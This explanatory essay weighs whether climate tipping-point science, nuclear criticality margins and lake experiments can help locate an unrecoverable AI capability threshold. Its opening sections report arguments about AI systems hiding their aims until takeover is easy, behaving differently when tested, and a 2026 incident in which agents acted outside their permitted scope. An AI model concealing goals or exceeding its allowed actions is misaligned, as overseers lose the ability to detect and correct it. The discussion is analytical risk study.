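# Climate tipping points and nuclear criticality margins as guides to unknown AI thresholds

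## A dangerous level of AI capability that nobody can locate

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly learn what a new system can do by building it and then testing it. When testers or the first users find a fault, the developer corrects it and moves on to the next system. Some researchers think this approach stops working at some level of capability, because a system above that level could resist correction or do lasting damage before anyone reacted. The unrecoverable threshold is the level of AI capability, if one exists, beyond which people could no longer correct a serious failure. Nobody can say where it lies, but a developer would need to know whether a system crosses it before building the system.

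Climate science and nuclear engineering both deal with similar thresholds. Parts of the climate may shift abruptly, and stay shifted, at a level of warming that scientists can only estimate. Uranium sustains a chain reaction once there is enough of it in the right arrangement, and engineers keep it below that point by a set margin. Whether AI developers can borrow some of these fields' methods depends a lot on what kind of threshold AI has. Researchers disagree about that, and some doubt there is one at all.

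### The cliff edge in fog

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known proponents of the view that such a threshold exists. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the book's website, they compare humanity to someone sprinting through dark and fog towards a cliff edge an unknown distance ahead. They accept that people who understood exactly how intelligence works might be able to walk along the edge, but AI engineers cannot even predict a new system's specific capabilities before running it. Yudkowsky and Soares think one possible location for the edge is the point at which AI can automate all of AI research, and that a company could reach it quietly, inside a laboratory, with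 no alarming event beforehand.

Their evidence that a threshold can be invisible comes from primates. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's but otherwise much like it, with no special component missing, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Someone comparing the brains alone would have struggled to say where the threshold lay. The comparison shows that gradual change inside a system can accompany an enormous change in what it achieves, but it is weaker evidence about how fast that happens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, and that the difference in power comes from accumulated knowledge and tools.

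The book also has a more careful version of the argument, which doesn't need a sudden jump. It is reproduced in the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a critical post by a researcher in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before and After. Before, an AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor able to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. People can survive a failed test only Before, but the results have to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a co-worker called Bob as mock dictator of your town before making him dictator of the country. Bob behaves well in the test, but the townspeople could still have beaten him up, so you have learned little about what he will do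 with an army.

Yudkowsky has been making this point for years. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. His *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates the point with space probes. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix faults after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve its battery management, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. NASA also lost contact with the Mars Observer, launched in 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Its engineers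 understood the physics very well and had experience with earlier probes, but they could not reproduce eleven months of those exact conditions on Earth.

A commenter under that post restates the idea in control engineering terms, saying that a failure becomes irretrievable when a system goes off course faster than its controller can bring it back. On this reading, the threshold depends on the AI and also on how quickly people notice trouble and how quickly they can act. Those two speeds can change.

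### Learning from each system in turn

The main alternative is iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and using what developers learn from each to make the next one safe. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the case for it in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can) as arriving in a single moment. On that view, developers could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, releasing a system helps safety because developers see real misuse and society has time to adapt.

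*A non-review* makes the more detailed argument that there would be no single moment of transition, because capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially, and different skills pass the human level at different times. Accidents should therefore come first and grow in size. For a catastrophe to arrive without them, some generation of AI systems would have to acquire a hidden goal, care about nothing short of taking over the world, identify with its more capable successors, and wait undetected for one of them to act, which the author finds very unlikely. If things do end badly, he expects that people will have missed many chances to prevent it. He also complains that the book dwells on reactors and spacecraft that failed and leaves out the ones that worked, a fair complaint about any argument from selected disasters.

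Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think the risks of AI arise more when people deploy it than when they develop it, and that deployment in dangerous settings is slow. With self-driving cars, better technology allowed more realistic driving, which yielded better data for improving the technology. This loop took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. An AI system would likewise have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They expect automation of AI development to increase gradually, with no sudden moment when self-improvement takes off. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They also distrust the obvious remedy of restricting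 who can have the technology. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank event that such restrictions make shocks more sudden when they do come. If he is right, restrictions adopted out of fear of an abrupt change could help cause one.

Some evidence supports the gradual picture. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, discusses a 2026 security incident involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions well outside their permitted scope. People survived this serious failure and could study it, as the gradualists predicted. But Pachocki does not conclude that the method is working well enough. He expects the current pace to continue into a period when AI increasingly drives its own development, and he writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly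 at maximum speed for much longer. He still wants to learn by iteration, but he also expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, which differs noticeably in tone from OpenAI's page the year before.

Part of the trouble is that "continuous" progress, in forecasting, means progress that stays on the trend you would have drawn from past data, and that trend can be very steep. Progress can therefore be predictable and still leave people very little time to react. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a single-author reply published by MIRI, objects that continuous progress can be steep and notes that OpenAI's own page predicts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s.

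Both sides accept that a dangerous region of AI capability exists, or could. *A non-review* accepts that AI systems may one day be so deeply built into infrastructure that they could cause an extinction-level event if they all turned malicious at once, but disputes that people would enter that region uninformed. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has complained that Yudkowsky often slides from "you must succeed on the first critical try" to "you can learn nothing before it". Yudkowsky's defenders answer, under the *Irretrievability* post, that the question was always whether people will learn *enough*. That seems the right question, but the general arguments can't settle it. One participant in the debate observes that conditions can differ in ways that don't matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

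### A boat that takes on water

An overloaded rowing boat can illustrate the terms climate scientists use for thresholds. Suppose you load sacks into the boat one at a time, and each sack lowers it slightly. If a wave rocks the boat, it settles back, so floating is a *stable state*, which the system returns to after a small disturbance. The weight of the cargo is the *control parameter*, the slowly changing condition that drives the system. Eventually the rim sits so low that a little water slops in. The water adds weight, the boat sinks lower, and more water comes in. This is *positive feedback*, a change that causes more of the same change. The load at which one more sack swamps the boat is the *tipping point*, a value of the control parameter at which a small further change moves the system into a different state from which it is hard to return.

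Removing that last sack does not refloat the boat, because it is now full of water. You would have to remove far more cargo than the sack that sank it, and then bail. This is called *hysteresis*, which means that a system returns to its earlier state by a different path from the one it took out of it.

A standard equation has the same behaviour. Let $x$ be the state of a system, $c$ the control parameter and $t$ time, and suppose that

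$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c + x - x^3.$$

The term $+x$ is the positive feedback, and $-x^3$ stops $x$ from growing without limit. If $c$ starts well below zero and rises slowly, $x$ creeps upward at first. When $c$ passes about 0.385, the lower resting state disappears and $x$ jumps from roughly −0.58 to roughly 1.15. It doesn't drop back until $c$ falls to about −0.385. If $+x$ is changed to $-x$, the feedback opposes change. Each value of $c$ then has exactly one resting state, and the jump and the hysteresis both vanish.

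If $x$ stands for people's ability to correct a failure, it might decline smoothly or collapse as AI capability, $c$, grows smoothly. The strength of the feedback determines which happens, so smooth growth in capability doesn't settle the debate about continuity.

In uranium, neutrons carry the feedback, and the multiplication factor *k* measures it as the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, could calculate beforehand roughly when its *k* would reach 1.

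### Four questions about a threshold

It helps to separate four questions that arguments about AI often run together.

1. Does a threshold exist?
2. Where does it lie?
3. Can anyone detect that it is getting close?
4. How far away should people stay if they cannot locate it?

Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. You can be sure that a boat will swamp at some load without knowing what that load is. If you carry only one sack, you can be quite safe without knowing either the load or any warning sign.

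Yudkowsky and Soares say a dangerous level of capability exists, while Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect a single decisive moment. Hardly anyone claims to know where that level is. The MIRI reply raises a complication. OpenAI hopes that a powerful AI will help solve the alignment problem, but nobody knows at what capability an AI could do that, at what capability it could cause a catastrophe, or which comes first. Developers do publish capability thresholds, but those mark where a company has promised stronger safeguards, not the estimated point beyond which recovery is impossible.

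Most of the disagreement is about detection. In *Will there be warning shots?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that damage need not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also doubt that developers could make good use of a warning. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

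A commenter under *A non-review* states the worry more precisely. Suppose that AI systems with hidden aims can reliably conceal them above capability level X, and that takeover becomes easy at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study such systems only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, since those were the ones bad at hiding. The argument depends on X being well below Y. If X is above Y, the gradualists get their warnings before hidden aims become reliably concealable.

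The remaining question is how far to stay from the threshold. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's 2025 page on this point. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025), he thought it tipped OpenAI towards releasing systems unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The MIRI reply would instead put the burden of proof on the developer. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes a position in between. It grants that every plan, theoretical or experimental, relies on solutions holding up where nobody has tested them, and concludes that developers should make the steps much smaller. Small steps only help if each one yields information before the next, so this advice depends on having a good method of detection.

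### When a method carries over

Two dangers can look alike and still call for different methods. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with AI deployed in civilian life, though people who warn of an AI arms race often compare AI to the weapons. Both technologies rely on fission, but nuclear power produced no equivalent race because accidents mostly hurt the country that had them. The choice of comparison here depends on who is harmed rather than on the physics.

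A method carries over only if the new case shares the features that make it work. The load line painted on a ship's hull, for example, shows how deep the ship can safely sit. It works because a given weight always lowers a given hull by the same amount, because anyone on the quay can read the mark, and because shipbuilders know from calculation and from lost ships how much hull must stay above the water. AI so far falls short on all three counts. Researchers have no agreed unit of capability that tracks danger, and they have no record of anyone crossing the threshold to learn from.

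Painting a load line on a ship's hull doesn't change how the sea behaves. But AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers change their systems and plans in response to the results.

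## Warning signals in the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Ocean doesn't react to being measured, so it is a fairly easy place to test the idea that warning signs appear before a system tips. Climate scientists have tried to test this on the overturning circulation, the ocean's largest system of currents. Some think they can already see warning signs. Others doubt that the data can show them, or that a tipping point is coming.

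The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) runs north near the surface and south at depth. Warm, salty water flows from the South Atlantic into the North Atlantic, where it cools and becomes dense enough to sink (*Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements*, 2025). If the circulation stopped, the climate around the North Atlantic would change severely, and distant monsoons could change too.

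The Atlantic overturning circulation could tip because it depends on salt that it carries north itself. Salty water is denser than fresh water, so it sinks more readily. If rain or melting ice from Greenland dilutes the surface of the North Atlantic, less water sinks, so the circulation slows and brings less salt, which leaves the surface fresher still. Researchers studying this positive feedback usually treat the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic as the control parameter. In many climate models, slowly increasing that flow eventually shuts the circulation down, and it restarts only after the flow has fallen well below the level that stopped it. Reconstructions of past climate also connect the circulation to the Dansgaard–Oeschger events of the last ice age, the strongest abrupt climate swings on record.

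### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they lose stability, much as an overloaded boat takes longer to right itself after a wave than a lightly loaded one. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*, and it is useful because it begins before the system tips.

Let $x$ be the system's distance from its resting state, and let $\lambda$ be its return rate, which measures how strongly it is pulled back. Without disturbances,

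$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\lambda x,$$

so $x$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$ and falls to about 37% of its starting value after a time $1/\lambda$. At the tipping point the resting state disappears. By then $\lambda$ has fallen to zero, because nothing pulls the system back any more.

Ecologists have pushed a whole lake towards a tipping point on purpose, but nobody can do that to the Atlantic. The weather disturbs it all the time, though. If the disturbances are random and have strength $\sigma$, the equation becomes

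$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is a random kick with an average of zero and a variance of $dt$. During each short step $dt$, the pull multiplies $x$ by $1 - \lambda\,dt$, which removes about $2\lambda V\,dt$ from the variance $V$ of $x$. The kick adds $\sigma^2\,dt$. The variance settles where the two amounts are equal:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Now suppose you take readings at intervals of $\Delta t$. Each reading equals the previous one multiplied by $e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$, plus the effect of kicks that arrived in between and have nothing to do with it. The correlation between successive readings, called the *autocorrelation*, is therefore

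$$\rho = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta t = 1$, the formulas give these values:

| Return rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |

Rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the classical early warning signals, have different weaknesses. The noise strength $\sigma$ appears in the formula for the variance but not in the formula for the autocorrelation, so a run of stormier decades can raise the variance even if the system's stability has not changed. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, points out that steadily growing noise can produce a strong upward trend in variance with no tipping point nearby.

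### Turning a trend into a date

If $\lambda$ is falling, you can try to predict when it will reach zero. Near a tipping point like the boat's, $\lambda^2$ is proportional to the remaining distance. For example, in the earlier equation $dx/dt = c + x - x^3$, $\lambda^2$ is close to $6.9 \times (0.385 - c)$ when $c$ is just below 0.385. If $c$ rises steadily, $\lambda^2$ falls along a straight line, so you can extend the line to zero and read off a date.

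Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 per year at the start of a record and 0.5 per year sixty years later. Its square has fallen from 1 to 0.25, or by 0.0125 a year, so the predicted tipping comes in year 80. On the same linear trend, $\lambda$ reaches 0.1 less than ten months before tipping. A disturbance would then take ten years to fade, so the variance would not have time to reach the 5 in the table. The largest changes in the signal come too late to use, so any forecast has to rely on the smaller changes before them.

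The date also depends on what kind of change is coming. In a transcritical bifurcation, which can be gradual and reversible, $\lambda$ rather than $\lambda^2$ falls linearly. Extrapolating from the same two readings then gives year 120, and the event would be much milder.

Even with clean simulated data, the tipping point is hard to locate. Masuda's method checks whether the variance curves upwards as theory predicts. He tried it on 100 simulated runs of a system that tips when its control parameter reaches about 3.08, and it gave a warning before the tipping point every time. But the earliest warnings, which came before the parameter reached 2.4, were the least accurate about the remaining distance, because they placed the tipping point well below its true value.

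### A forecast of collapse around mid-century

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, applied this kind of extrapolation to the real ocean. Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, which is far too short a period, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen instead used sea surface temperature in the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland. Climate model simulations suggest that this temperature tracks the strength of the circulation, and records of it go back to 1870. They removed the seasonal cycle from these records. They also subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans, because this region warms faster than the average.

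They then calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a 50-year window that moved along the record to 2020. Both rose above the range of natural variation in windows centred on about 1970 and stayed above it. Despite its weakness, variance was the better signal here because it needs less data. When 50 years of data are enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data.

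To estimate when the circulation would tip, they assumed that it had been in equilibrium until some year and that the push towards tipping had grown linearly since then. The best fit put that year at 1924, and extending the trend to the tipping point gave a date of 2057. They also fitted the whole model directly to the data, without moving windows, which gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

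These figures are easy to confuse with those in the preprint, where Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a central estimate of 2057 with an interval of 2034 to 2128. The published version still gives 2057 as the result of the extrapolation, but the interval goes with 2065.

The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen produced it by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times and estimating the date again from each simulation, so it shows only how much the date could vary through random noise if the model is right. They say that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work, and their check on the temperature record gives some idea of how much larger. When they subtracted the global warming trend once, as earlier researchers had, instead of twice, the central estimate moved 58 years later, to 2123, and the interval moved to 2075–2288. Subtracting it three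 times gave 2068. They chose two because it best matched a more direct estimate of the circulation, but that comparison used less than fifty years of data, from 1957 to 2004.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that even if the circulation has a tipping point and is approaching it, the uncertainties are too large to estimate the time of collapse from historical data. One of their main concerns is that early ocean measurements are sparser than recent ones, so researchers have to fill more gaps in the early part of the record. The way they fill those gaps changes the statistics used to make the estimate.

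Better data would only partly help. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, tested the extrapolation on simulated systems whose equations they knew. It worked reasonably well shortly before a tipping point when the push kept going in one direction, but its accuracy dropped quickly at longer range. In one simulation, the push came close to the tipping point and then turned back. The method correctly detected a loss of stability but predicted a collapse that didn't happen. It also failed when a system had to pass two tipping points in turn, because the trend before the first contained no information about the second. In another test, the part of the system that recovered most slowly was unrelated to the tipping, and it hid the trend until shortly before the tipping point.

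### Alarms without a tipping point

A real rise in variance and autocorrelation does not necessarily mean that a system is about to tip. Both can rise in a version of the earlier equation that has no tipping point, $dx/dt = c - x - x^3$. As $c$ increases from $-2$ to $0$, the system's resting point moves from $x = -1$ to $x = 0$ and its return rate falls from 4 to 1. Its variance therefore quadruples and its autocorrelation rises.

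Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, found the same thing in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. They slowly added fresh water to two versions of the model. The circulation tipped in the version with a strong salt feedback but changed smoothly and reversibly in the version with a weak one. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both versions, as did the signal from a third measure, based on the return rate itself.

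Changes in the data can also produce false warning signals. If measurements become more frequent over time, filling in the values between them can make the variance rise. Averaging over a growing number of records can make the autocorrelation rise. Rietkerk and colleagues mention a widely used ocean dataset that fills gaps with the 1971–2000 average, which makes the early years look artificially stable because they have the most gaps. More accurate buoys have also replaced the buckets of water in which sailors once measured sea temperature. A sudden event can produce false signals too. In a climate simulation that included the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in 1257, apparent warning signals covered between a fifth and a quarter of the Earth's surface. They were no longer significant once Rietkerk and colleagues accounted for the similar weather in neighbouring places.

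There is also a mistake in reasoning that good data can't fix. If a tipping point is approaching, a warning signal is quite likely. It doesn't follow that if you see a warning signal, a tipping point is quite likely. Rietkerk and colleagues compare this to a car alarm, which will probably go off if someone breaks in, although most of the time it is probably a passing lorry. To get from one probability to the other you need Bayes' rule. Let $T$ mean that a tipping point is approaching, $N$ that none is, and $S$ that you have seen the signal. Then

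$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(N \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid N)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(N)}.$$

The last fraction is the *prior odds*, meaning how likely tipping seemed before you saw the signal. The fraction before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the signal appears with and without an approaching tipping point.

Rietkerk and colleagues worked through a toy example. They supposed that a warning indicator had risen with a Kendall's tau of 0.3, where Kendall's tau measures how consistently something rises, up to a maximum of 1. A standard test would call this trend statistically significant, and a careless reader might conclude that the chance of tipping was above 95%. They then ran their simple ocean model with and without an approaching tipping point and compared how often each version produced such a trend. The likelihood ratio was $0.53/2.77 = 0.191$, so the trend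 was about five times as likely *without* a tipping point. They also supposed that experts thought tipping half as likely as no tipping, which gives prior odds of 0.5. The result is

$$0.191 \times 0.5 = 0.0955, \qquad \frac{0.0955}{1 + 0.0955} \approx 0.087,$$

or a probability of about 8.7%. The calculation is hypothetical. Rietkerk and colleagues chose the trend and the model's settings arbitrarily, and they warn against drawing any conclusion from it about the real Atlantic.

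If the prior odds that a system is about to tip are 0.5, the probability is one in three. A "significant" warning signal with a likelihood ratio of about a fifth lowers that probability to roughly 9%, presumably because a system about to tip would usually have produced a stronger trend. A likelihood ratio of 5 would instead raise it to about 71%. The result therefore depends heavily on what the signal looks like when nothing is wrong, but studies of real climate data usually compare it only with random variation.

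Rietkerk and colleagues point out that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so even a fairly small chance of tipping could justify raising the alarm. They object to the strength of the claims. A confident forecast that turns out wrong could make people less willing to listen to the next one.

### Tipping without an alarm

The signals can also be absent before a real collapse. The discussion so far has assumed that the resting state gradually weakens and then disappears, but a system can also leave a resting state that is still stable.

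In *noise-induced tipping*, a chance disturbance pushes a system out of its current state, sometimes even when it is far from its tipping point. If $B$ is the height of the barrier the system must cross and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, the average wait is roughly proportional to $e^{2B/\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, halving the barrier from 4 to 2 makes the wait about 55 times shorter. The barrier gets lower as a system approaches its tipping point, so noise matters most near the end. In the model that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted to the Atlantic, a rise in variance becomes detectable with 50 years of data roughly 60 years before the tipping date. From about 20 years before that date, the average wait for a chance collapse is shorter than the 50-year data window, which leaves about 40 years in which the warning is useful.

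*Rate-induced tipping* happens when changing conditions move a system's resting state faster than the system can follow. Similarly, you can carry a full bowl of soup anywhere in a room if you walk slowly, but it spills if you set off suddenly. The resting state is stable at each moment, so $\lambda$ need not approach zero and there may be no slowing down to detect. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen accept that fast climate change could make a collapse more likely in this way. Rietkerk and colleagues leave rate-induced tipping out of their analysis because these early warning signals can't anticipate it.

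Machine learning might detect some of what the classical signals miss. In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on about a million simulated examples to estimate how close a system is to tipping. They report that it beat variance and autocorrelation on average across 14 test systems, and that it also worked on kinds of tipping absent from its training. These results are encouraging, but a network trained on simulations still depends on the real system resembling something in them.

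Cascades, in which one part of the climate tips and can cause another to tip, pose a different problem. For instance, meltwater from a collapsing Greenland ice sheet could shut down the Atlantic circulation. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system driving a faster one and tested whether the extrapolation method could predict which runs would end with the fast system tipping. The method kept some skill when the effect on the fast system grew in proportion to changes in the slow one, but it did no better than random guessing when the slow system affected the fast one only while the slow system was collapsing.

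The fast system, here the Atlantic circulation, does not change while the slow system, here an ice sheet, approaches its tipping point. The circulation's resting state begins to weaken only when the ice sheet tips, and the circulation collapses before the ice sheet has finished collapsing. Any warning lasts about as long as the slow system's collapse, even if the original push took decades or centuries. Ice sheets take a long time to melt, so this might still leave a useful interval for the Atlantic. But a century of monitoring only the ocean before the ice sheet tipped would show no sign of danger.

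### Whether the circulation can collapse at all

Research from 2025 and 2026 has reopened the question of whether the circulation can stop completely, which the forecasts assumed it could. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse gas levels and extreme inputs of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean draw deep water up to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink in either the Atlantic or the Pacific. A Pacific circulation did appear in almost all the models, but it was too weak to balance all the water rising in the Southern Ocean.

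Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, looked for hysteresis directly. In a climate model with a melting Greenland ice sheet, they warmed the world by up to 10°C and then cooled it. The circulation became weak enough to count as "collapsed" under a definition based on its strength, but it weakened roughly in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the world cooled, as you would expect without a tipping point. This is a single model, and Rietkerk and colleagues note that the most complex climate models may be too stable in some regions. Still, the result shows that a collapse in the everyday sense is not the same as a tipping point.

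Other recent work, by contrast, supports the view that the danger of a collapse is real and getting closer. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) slowly added fresh water to a detailed simulation of the ocean, and the circulation collapsed. A few decades before the collapse, the simulated Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, jumped 219 km north within two years. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north there since 1993, which van Westen and Dijkstra take as indirect evidence that the circulation is already weakening. Their simulation also produced a northward drift before the jump, but the jump is the more distinctive sign. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also supports the view that a collapse is getting closer.

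Scientists disagree about whether the circulation has weakened so far. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) argues that it hasn't. This matters for forecasts that give a date for collapse, because they also rely on a temperature fingerprint instead of direct measurements. More fundamentally, *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that it isn't always clear whether a simulated collapse is a move to a second stable state or only a long excursion from the first.

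The evidence is firmer for more modest claims. Climate models agree that the circulation will weaken until 2100, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026). None of the latest generation of models assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, showed an abrupt collapse this century. But the IPCC has lowered its confidence that there will be no such collapse from high to medium. A serious weakening seems likely, and a sudden, irreversible collapse seems possible but unproven. The early warning signals do little to settle whether a collapse is coming, because reading them as a countdown assumes that a tipping point exists.

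### What the method needs

Anyone who applies critical slowing down to other systems, including researchers who look for it in neural networks, has to check four conditions that the Atlantic only partly meets.

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation describe fluctuations around a fixed point, so they mean little if the system was already drifting. Rietkerk and colleagues note that in real systems it can be hard to tell a stable state from a long, slow transition. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had to assume that the Atlantic circulation was in a stable state until 1924.

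The push has to be slow compared with the system's recovery, so that fluctuations have time to settle at each new value of the control parameter. For most parts of the climate, nobody knows these two speeds well enough to compare them. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the system approaches its tipping point, because its recovery slows down but the push doesn't.

Detecting these warning signals requires a long record. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) looked for them in a full climate model to which researchers had added fresh water until the circulation collapsed. They could get up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The real circulation has been monitored directly for 22 years. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026), a review of the field, describes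 many climate records as too short or too full of gaps for these methods.

Finally, scientists need to know the mechanism that would cause the tipping. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the statistical signals before a simulated collapse depended on which period they analysed. They proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which is part of the salt feedback. In their simulation this transport reached a minimum before the collapse, and reconstructions of the present ocean suggest it is heading the same way. Rietkerk and colleagues welcome signals of this kind but ask how often they would appear if the circulation were not going to tip. To answer that, researchers have to understand the feedback well enough to simulate the ocean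 both with and without a tipping point.

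## A lake pushed towards a tipping point on purpose

Ecologists can disturb one lake and leave a similar one alone for comparison, which is impossible with the Atlantic. A group from several American universities has done this for decades at Peter Lake and Paul Lake, two small lakes in Michigan separated by an earth bank. Their experiments are probably the best evidence that early warning signals work outside computer models and laboratories.

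### Forty-two bass

In the experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to change which fish dominated Peter Lake. Paul Lake, used for comparison, held between 200 and 330 adult largemouth bass, which eat smaller fish. Peter Lake had about 39, and most of its other fish were small species that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water. The team added 12 adult bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 that July. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake contained about 1,281 young bass.

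The team expected the bass to eat many of the small fish and scare the rest into the shallows. Larger zooplankton would then thrive and eat more of the algae, and the numbers of both would swing up and down until the lake settled into a state like Paul Lake's. This is roughly what happened, and by mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

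The researchers emptied fish traps, hauled nets and took water samples in both lakes every day in summer. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. Carpenter and colleagues used the daily chlorophyll readings to calculate the early warning signals over the previous 28 days. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results, while longer ones made it harder to see when something had changed.

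The first sign came in late 2008, when slow fluctuations began to outweigh fast ones in Peter Lake. Variance was high there for most of 2009. In July 2009, about 13 months before the two lakes converged, the return rate fell close to zero, meaning that disturbances hardly faded from one day to the next. Paul Lake had the same weather but showed no such pattern. In the three years before the experiment, Peter Lake's chlorophyll had varied less than Paul Lake's, relative to its average. A test also found nonlinear behaviour, which abrupt shifts involve, in Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not in Paul Lake (p = 0.184).

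The signals came more than a year before the end of the shift, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether anyone could still have reversed the change at that point, and the dates give some reason to doubt it. The last bass were added on 22 July 2009, in the middle of the weeks when the return rate was near zero. By then the bass were reproducing, and the shift ran to completion without further additions.

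### Acting on the alarm

In a later experiment led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia, the researchers did act on the warning. They gradually added nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake. These nutrients feed cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria that can cover a lake in a thick and sometimes toxic bloom. The researchers decided beforehand to stop adding nutrients once there was enough evidence that Peter Lake had departed from normal. To measure that evidence, they used each new reading to update a statistic that compared the lake's warning signals with those of an undisturbed lake.

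The team stopped adding nutrients when the signals crossed the preset level. The algae declined until Peter Lake resembled the undisturbed lake, while another lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia (2017), the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. Pace said the method could help lake managers if they can cut nutrients quickly, but that reducing them from the start would be better.

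The quick recovery makes this a better test of management than of tipping points. If the lake had passed a tipping point with strong hysteresis, it should have stayed green for some time after the nutrients stopped. So either the team stopped early enough, or there was no tipping point and the algae were following the supply of nutrients. *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, a review of the group's own work by Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, offers some support for the second explanation. They had fertilised Peter Lake in nine years of a 33-year study, and in seven of those years the average amount of algae over the season rose in proportion to the nutrients.

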